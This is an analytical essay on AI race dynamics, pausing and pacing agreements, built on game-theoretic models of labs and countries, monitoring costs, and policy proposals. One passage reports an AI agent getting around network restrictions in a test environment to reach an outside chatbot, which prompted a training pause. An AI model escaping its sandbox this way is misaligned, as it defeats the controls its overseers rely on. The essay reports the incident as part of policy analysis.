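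Most of the available numbers measure the effort put into safety research. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels, that it used about 6 percent of its research computing power for safety in one week of 2026. This figure doesn't measure how much safer the work made Anthropic's models. The AI Futures Project notes that a risk report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, contains no quantitative estimates of risk.

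Outside assessors could produce figures in the right units by estimating the same model's hazard before and after a period of safety work. Suppose they put it at 1 percent a month at first and 0.8 percent a month after six months of research at the usual level. Safety knowledge would have grown by ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, which is 0.037 a month and about 43 percent of the fitted productivity. If the assessors were right and the knowledge carried over to stronger models, a short pause at any point in roughly the first 14 months of Gan's takeoff period would lower risk, but no policy could meet both his ceiling and his deadline.

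## What one developer's delay achieves when rivals respond

The takeoff calculations so far cover only a single lab. When several labs are close together, one lab's pause leaves the others' models as dangerous as before, and it may also change how quickly the others develop theirs. The lab that pauses falls behind, even though everyone shares the protection its pause provides.

### Safety at the price of speed

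*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives an early model of this trade-off. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

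Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The same cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, the two effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

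If capabilities are public, the leader knows the size of its lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s and the level of enmity is e, winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth s × (1 − e). The leader therefore stays ahead as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3, it can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 at full enmity (e = 1) or 0.6 at half enmity (e = 0.5) without being overtaken.

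With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Adding teams also raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. With μ = 10 and e = 1, for example, going from two such teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

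Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dispute the result about information. In their model, luck affects who wins, so a small gain in speed may not be worth the added danger. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, unless a slight advantage nearly guarantees victory.

Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens if one team refuses to cut corners, but it can be calculated from their model. Suppose two teams are at full enmity, with μ = 1 and capabilities unknown, and one commits publicly to full safety. If its rival stays at s = 0.5, the rival wins seven times in eight, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 percent. But the rival no longer needs to take as much risk to win, and its best reply is to raise its safety to about 0.82. That lowers the risk of disaster to about 12 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the rival's response.

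### More competitors, and a race nobody should want to win

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it.

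A firm that drops out still suffers any catastrophe that the others cause, as Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026). For example, suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and otherwise earns its builder 10. Building it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −20. The firm is therefore better off by 8 if it builds AGI first, and would be even if the catastrophe cost 1,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise finds that the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision about when to move.

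The cancellation holds only if dropping out does not lower the risk. If dropping out reduced the chance that anyone builds AGI from 100 to 90 percent, staying out would be worth −18 when the catastrophe is a loss of 100, so the firm would still race. With a loss of 1,000, staying out would be worth −180 and racing −192, so the firm should quit.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to caution, because its competitors respond by slowing down. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer.

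Economists have not settled how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), models players who compete through an unsafe activity that would destroy them all if it passed an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. A merger that reduced three labs to two would therefore raise the risk in Polborn's model and lower it in the other model.

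### When waiting brings knowledge

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

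Losing can still be bad enough to make a gamble attractive. Suppose a state that is behind will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys hastily, it has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 30 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of failing harmlessly and then losing. Let the harm to the state be 1 from a disaster, e from losing and 0 from winning. The expected harm is 0.2 + 0.5e from gambling and e from waiting, so the state should gamble if e is above 0.4.

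If the leader waits, the lagging state may catch up, and Stafford and colleagues find that this can raise or lower the risk. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so a delay that closes the gap adds danger. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety while behind and takes more care once it catches up. A leader that expects its rival to be reckless also has a reason to deploy early, because winning ends the rival's chance to cause a disaster.

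In this model, safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example with e = 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version whenever its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent, but both can hold back when the risk is above about 20 percent. Research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the chance of a disaster over the whole race, because the dangerous version would become worth using.

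### The hurdle that a month of delay must clear

Gan puts three rival labs into the takeoff model to calculate how much delay each would accept. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth 1, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it.

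The value of a month, V, is again the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay avoids. Here the labs delay by doing less research throughout the period instead of pausing. If all three arrive a month later, the hazard falls by V and one of them still wins the prize. The only loss is from discounting, at 3 percent a year or 0.0025 a month. Under a rule that binds every lab, another month of delay is therefore worthwhile whenever V is above 0.0025.

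A lab that delays alone gets a worse bargain:

- It removes only a third of V, because its rivals' hazards do not change.
- It still loses 0.0025 to discounting.
- Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. With a prize of 3, that is an expected loss of about 0.05, or 0.025 of the lab's total stake of 2.

The lab accepts the month's delay only if V/3 is above 0.0275, so V has to exceed about 0.083. This threshold is 33 times as high as the one under a common rule.

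Discounting supplies 0.0025 of the hurdle. Another 0.005 is there because two thirds of the protection goes to rivals, whose losses the lab ignores. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The contest for the prize supplies the remaining 0.075. Removing either of the last two forces slows the race a great deal:

| Who decides, and what they count | Hurdle | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
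|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs that count all the hazard they add | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate labs with no contest for the prize | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is not a permanent halt, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, so 0.06 percent of it exceeds all the computing power the lab started with. If the common rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the risk is 47 percent.

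Risk is higher under racing than under the common rule because the labs are in a contest and because each counts only part of the hazard it adds. The contest's share of the difference depends on which of these two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction. If the labs first start to count all the hazard they add, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed.

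Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then calculates how strongly the contest must reward speed to make that worthwhile. In the fitted version, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Because the level of racing is assumed, these results do not show that the prize makes real labs race this hard. The common rule maximises the labs' own profits and leaves out their customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

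More labs make the race faster in this model. Going from two labs to four raises the hurdle from 0.050 to 0.106 and the research share from 11 percent to the maximum of 95 percent. If labs published every capability finding immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would move all of them forward. In practice labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

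### When one lab slows down alone

Gan also fixes one lab's research share at a low level and lets the other two choose their best response:

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk if all three follow the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, the rule achieves less than a third as much when it binds one lab as it would if it bound all three. In the top row, the risk would be about 61 percent if the rivals carried on at 50 percent, so their response lowers it by only 4 more points. With one lab out of contention, each of the others has a nearly even chance of winning the prize. An extra month's lead improves its odds slightly more than before, but the lab also has more to lose in a catastrophe, so it slows down a little.

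How rivals respond depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were worth less than three times a lab's existing business, a slight slowdown by one lab would make its rivals speed up. At exactly three times, the figure Gan uses, rivals would not react to a slight slowdown.

A lab that holds back lowers its own chance of winning the prize. By the model's formulas, a lab that cuts its research share to 10 percent arrives almost ten months after its rivals, and its chance falls from 33 percent to about 19 percent. If it cuts its share to 0.06 percent, its chance falls to about 1 percent.

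A short pause may work better, though the racing model excludes it by holding each lab to one constant share. On the full-speed path of the single-lab model, a brief pause was worth 0.117 a month on the first day and 0.088 at month 12. Both figures are above the racing hurdle of 0.083, so even a selfish lab would gain from pausing briefly at either point while its rivals kept going. The lab's best pause starting on the first day would last about four months and lower the total risk from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent. But if the productivity of safety research were below about 70 percent of the fitted figure, even a brief pause on the first day would leave the lab worse off.

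### Lower risk, and where the model stops fitting

When the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the racing hurdle is about 0.017, or 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, while one lab following it alone would lower the risk only to about 18.5 percent if its rivals did not respond.

The contest causes less of the haste in this case. Removing it before the hazard externality closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, and removing it afterwards closes 20 percent. The average of the two is 44 percent, compared with 65 percent in the main scenario, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

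In several ranges, no strength of contest makes a 50 percent research share the labs' best choice:

- **The full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent.** Delay then saves so little hazard that discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs beyond 50 percent.
- **The takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.** The same danger falls in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure costs more and delay is worth less.
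- **A year's pause would leave a risk above about 49 percent.** Safety research is then too unproductive for slower development to save enough hazard.
- **State hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total.** Slowing down then adds too much exposure.

The first item on this list excludes the median views in surveys of AI researchers, which put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. The labs may still race in cases that do not fit the list. When Gan keeps the strength of the contest at its main value and shortens the takeoff period to 9 or 12 months, the labs race at the maximum of 95 percent.

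### An accord about safety that leaves speed alone

Six companies (OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, Google, Anthropic and xAI) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The pledges are still voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

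The accord does not mention how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it leaves the racing hurdle at 0.083. Making the commitments legally binding would not change that. The accord could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, even though the labs would respond by raising their research share to 75 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

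Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive, the full-speed risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace, but they would race faster, so it would fall only to 66 percent. This response is milder than the one Stafford and colleagues describe, because safety work still lowers the total risk.

The model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up. Its labs give a 75 percent share to research and 25 percent to safety, which leaves nothing for customers. They accept this because their payoffs exclude revenue from services, which real labs need. The model also does not measure what auditors might find or prevent, so it cannot show that the accord will fail as a safety measure.

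### OpenAI's pause

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent got around network restrictions in a test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models from that day until October 1. The pause also covered evaluations and internal use of models with tools, while ChatGPT and other public services kept running, a Chinese newspaper reported (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

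An 11-day pause makes little difference in the model. If OpenAI were one of Gan's three labs at the start of the takeoff period, arriving 11 days later would lower its chance of the prize by about 0.6 percentage points. The pause would lower the total risk by about 0.35 percentage points if safety research continued throughout and development then resumed at its old pace. A pause this short mainly gives a lab time to fix a known fault, and the model does not include that benefit.

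Little is known about how rivals responded. Anthropic's chief executive had also called for a slowdown. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic responded to its own security incidents by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing non-essential training, so these steps are not evidence that OpenAI's restraint made a competitor slow down. Labs do not publish the share of computing power they use for capability research, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google, Meta or xAI changed pace during those 11 days. Even if one had, the pause was probably too short to distinguish a reaction to OpenAI from ordinary changes in training schedules.

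The US government did not follow the pause's example. President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the US could provoke a race by rushing to win one. If they are right, the US could slow down for a time with less risk of being overtaken. Gan's racing model cannot be used to test this because all three of its labs are American.

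## When rivals have reason to slow down together

In most of the racing models so far, each developer chooses its pace once and cannot respond when a rival changes speed. If developers can watch each other and adjust, the shared danger may deter them from rushing, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when this would lead profit-seeking firms to slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

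### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Two firms each choose how fast to advance their capabilities, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur, at a hazard rate that may rise with that firm's distance above the threshold. This is a state hazard, so it continues during a pause until the threshold reaches that firm's level.

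A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by α − β a year. Development costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Firms that follow the racing strategy go at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on its position:

- **Behind its rival:** it races until it catches up.
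- **Ahead of its rival:** it may race a little further, then pauses until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. If safety is too far behind, it keeps racing.
- **Tied with its rival:** it races up to the threshold and then advances along it at speed g. If the two are slightly above the threshold they pause, and if they are far above it they race.

The follower always races because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so catching up raises the follower's profit without adding risk. Catching up also shortens the leader's wait before the two can pace together, which gives the leader more reason to wait.

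### When both firms gain from pacing

Suppose the firms are tied at the threshold and the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above it. If they pace together, they face no risk and their profits grow by g(α − β) a year. At a discount rate r, each unit of current yearly profit is then worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If they race, profits grow faster, but the hazard acts like extra discounting:

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

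Pacing is at least as good as racing for both firms when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing from full speed to g.

For example, let g = 0.5, α − β = 0.02, r = 0.05 and λ = 0.02. Pacing is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.01), or 25 years of current profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02 + 0.02), or 20 years. Racing adds 1 percentage point to annual growth but carries a 2 percent annual risk of losing everything. With the other values unchanged, pacing is better whenever the hazard exceeds 1 percent a year.

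Firms that have already gone above the threshold have less reason to stop, because they would forgo growth during the pause and still be in danger. With these numbers, tied firms should pause if safety will catch up within about nine years and race if it will take longer. Two firms that would have paced from the start may therefore refuse to slow down later.

### Why they may race anyway

Let α be 0.05 and β be 0.03, which keeps the difference at 0.02. If each firm had to choose a speed permanently and ignore the other, one firm's payoffs would be:

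| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 25 | 13.3 |
| Firm races | 28.6 | 20 |

Each firm would do better by racing, whatever its rival did, so both would race and get 20, although both would get 25 if they both paced. If the firms can see each other, a firm that starts to race makes its rival race too. It can then expect about 20, instead of the 28.6 it would get by racing alone, so it does better to keep pacing.

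The same ability to respond does not help a firm that expects its rival to race regardless. That firm gets 20 from racing and 13.3 from pacing, so it races. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is high enough for a leader to slow down on its own. Suppose a firm slightly ahead of its rival has just reached the threshold. Slowing to speed g for a moment avoids a hazard of λ, but lowers all its later profits at a rate of (1 − g)α. If the rival never slows down, the leader gets nothing back, so slowing pays only if λ is above (1 − g)α. This gives three regions:

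| Hazard above the threshold | Range in the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 1% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 1% to 2.5% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 2.5% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle region, an agreement could work without fines, because each firm only needs to believe that the other will pace and will respond to cheating. Below the lower limit, either firm would do better by racing, so neither can credibly promise to pace forever.

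The lower limit reflects the firms' profits, not the public interest, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster harms the firms only by ending their profits. In the example, both firms would keep racing despite a 0.9 percent yearly chance of human extinction. The firms would be easier to restrain if they counted some of the harm to everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than α, firms in the middle region can earn more by taking turns at risky development above the threshold than by pacing. Taking turns is still voluntary, but it is more dangerous than pacing.

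### Safety progress, patience and secrecy

Faster safety progress favours pacing because the firms give up less growth by slowing down. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example lowers the two limits from 1 and 2.5 percent to 0.4 and 1 percent. At a hazard of 2 percent, racing would no longer be an equilibrium. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, even a g very close to 1 does not rule out racing, because that distance grows so slowly at full speed that the firms take little risk.

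Patience doesn't affect the limits when the hazard is constant, but it does when the hazard rises with distance, because a race then becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts and patient firms give those later years more weight. With the other figures from the example unchanged, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 3 percent reduces the steepness at which pacing becomes an equilibrium by more than 40 percent.

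Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm can race unnoticed during the lag and keep the resulting lead even if its rival then responds.

In the example, firms can keep pacing with a lag of up to 25 years if the hazard is 2 percent, but only up to 1.7 years if it is 1.1 percent. AI profits and risks may change much faster than in the example. If every rate were ten times as high, the maximum lags would be 2.5 years and about two months. A lag of a few months therefore matters mainly when pacing is only slightly better than racing. If the hazard is above its upper limit, a lag of any length does no harm, because each firm would pace whatever the other did.

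Firms could also follow strategies that depend on everything that has happened so far. Even then, racing is the only outcome if the hazard is below the lower limit and firms are impatient enough. In the example, the discount rate and hazard would have to add up to more than 17 percent a year.

For r above α and g above one half, Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. A firm can always pause, and its rival then has its own reason to wait for safety, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. This guarantees each firm a minimum payoff. An equilibrium with too much danger would give a firm less than this minimum, so the firm would abandon it. The bound is informative only when racing is not an equilibrium. If racing is an equilibrium, the bound is at least as high as the risk from racing at full speed from the start, which is the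 highest risk possible in the model.

The model differs most from real AI development in assuming that both firms know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it. In the example, a firm that estimated the hazard at 0.5 percent would race even if its rival estimated it at 3 percent. The threshold also rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, so they cannot raise it faster by moving researchers to safety work.

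### How long a rival needs to catch up

Governments have the same reasons to restrain each other, but they may be better able to hide a programme. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning or copying the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

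A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than six months. If the follower's own research runs at a steady pace and diffusion initially supplies u times as much progress, then

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With u = 4, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. Gan's full model also gives 12 months as the longest the leader can pause alone without being overtaken.

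A joint pause can last longer. Using the same illustrative hazards as in his single-lab model, Gan finds these probabilities of a catastrophe caused by either country:

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

The follower's participation hardly matters in the first year, because the follower would have spent that year catching up to where the leader stopped. An agreement is valuable because it allows the pause to continue into a second and third year.

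These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff period safely. If each country remains dangerous until its own takeoff period ends, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent risk. Much of this risk comes from the follower, whose safety research is half as productive in the model.

### Why an agreement can run out of time

Each country might still gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Gan assigns illustrative values of 2.5 to mutual restraint, 3.2 to cheating that goes unanswered, and 1.0 to an open race. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month. If they discover it within a response window of w months, before the cheat has taken the lead, the other country restarts its own programme and an open race begins.

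Cheating does not pay if

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

which requires m × w to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. The largest acceptable m is therefore about 0.056, and the response window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster:

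| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the agreement is worth less than an open race, which is worth 1.0, even though the gap in capability has not changed. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it means the agreement isn't worthwhile even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the agreement is worthwhile only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, it is worthwhile until month 25.5, because a safer agreement gives each country more to lose by cheating.

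This standard of monitoring deters cheating but does not prevent it. Inspectors would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time. A government that wanted no more than a 10 percent chance of being overtaken would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay even at the start.

The dates also depend on what a country loses by being overtaken. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still finishes the takeoff period first. The 18.9-month limit therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it against its rival immediately.

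A higher risk makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it can undermine the agreement in Gan's. If a full-speed race carries the 80 percent risk from Gan's simulation, a country that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not believable. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries have so little to gain from cooperating that the agreement lasts only a few days.

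### Proposals for spending the lead

The US lead over China limits how long the US can delay without an agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's lead at four to eight months. In August 2026, it proposed four ways to use that time: a pause, minimum shares of computing power (for example, 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research), a nine-month lag on the models used for AI research, or a cap on each company's risk of about 1 percent a month.

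The AI Futures Project argues that slowing US companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If China keeps racing, the risk still depends on the choice of rule. In Gan's simulation, a cap on monthly risk lowers the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent. The rule requiring older models raises the global probability to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, so the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. Minimum shares of computing power for capability and safety research spread the delay more evenly. Setting them at 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety lowers the global probability to 41 percent.

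Amodei proposed a three-step plan in September 2026. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wants to gain time for safety work without giving up the US lead.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines talks with China and continued export controls, which are meant to keep China from getting advanced chips. Gan's model gives some support for protecting the lead, but more for guarding algorithms than for restricting chips. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months.

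Amodei's November essay also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI improves itself, and pace the frontier. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

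Similar doubts apply to milder rules. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to set up a lasting agreement. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's long-term scenario, the US and China pause from 2035 to 2040. That is more than three times as long as a pause could last in Gan's main example, so it would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or some way to stop computing power from growing.

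In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that months are the wrong measure of the US lead over China in AI. The US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and this advantage becomes more valuable as AI systems do more of the research. Parrack acknowledges that the advantage could shrink if China pooled its computing power and the US did not, or if export controls failed.

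But Gan assumes a larger advantage than nine to one in his main case. In his model, research speed scales with the square root of computing power, so a country with a ninth of the leader's computing power would do its own research a third as fast. The follower in his main case does its own research only 13 percent as fast as the leader. For followers at 27 and 42 percent, with the same six-month lag, he finds that an agreement lasts 8 months and 2.5 months, respectively.

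In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the US cannot stop while China continues, but says Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination. If such an advantage would not lead to domination, the US could lose part of its lead without disaster, and could delay longer than these proposals assume.

### Who sets the pace, and who enforces it

A company that is ahead has a commercial interest in rules that keep others behind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning it. Karpf doubts that the industry can be trusted to restrain itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

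How far this objection applies depends on how an agreement affects the gap between firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader gives up its advantage by waiting for its rival to catch up. A pause that stops every firm where it is preserves the leader's advantage, so it is easier to suspect that the pause serves the leader.

The other main complaint is about enforcement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Fudenberg and Koh's results partly answer this. They suggest that evaluators such as METR could make pacing easier to sustain just by revealing progress before deployment, because the prospect of a race would then deter cheating. But this works only if the hazard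 to the firms' own profits is above the lower limit. Below that limit, firms would race even if evaluators revealed their progress, and only penalties could stop them.

Evaluators also have to know where AI research is happening. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by using computing power that nobody monitors. Lifland therefore wants companies to report how they use all their computing power, and wants outside auditors to check the reports. The think tank IFP recommends that the US and China use their existing talks on AI to prepare ways for countries to verify each other's restraint.

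In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. According to the Center for American Progress, their letter did not say what those tools should be. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that if nobody works out the details in advance, policymakers will adopt a flawed version in a hurry.

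## How the answer depends on whose welfare is counted

Two people can agree about every hazard in these models and still disagree about delay, because one counts the years people alive today can expect to live and the other counts the chance that civilization survives. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses only the first measure. He had planned to analyse the second too but left it for later work, which he says might never get done. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

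Even among people who count only existing lives, the best launch date depends on how they value a year of life.

### Longer lives and better lives

The basic timing formula for existing people gives the next year and a year five centuries away the same weight. Bostrom also considers people who care less about each successive year, at a discount rate ρ (rho), and who expect the quality of life to rise from q₀ before the launch to q₁ after it. They should wait until the launch risk has fallen to

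p* = [m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁) × (m₁ + ρ)] / (m₀ + ρ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are again the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research lowers the launch risk. A lower p* means a longer wait. If the launch risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delays are:

| Discount rate | Life after launch is equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
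|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait if life after the launch is only longer. The centuries that people stand to gain lose most of their value, while the next few decades, which a failed launch would take from them, keep most of theirs. But if life after the launch is also much better, discounting shortens the wait, because each year of delay replaces a year of better life with an ordinary one, and impatient people mind that more.

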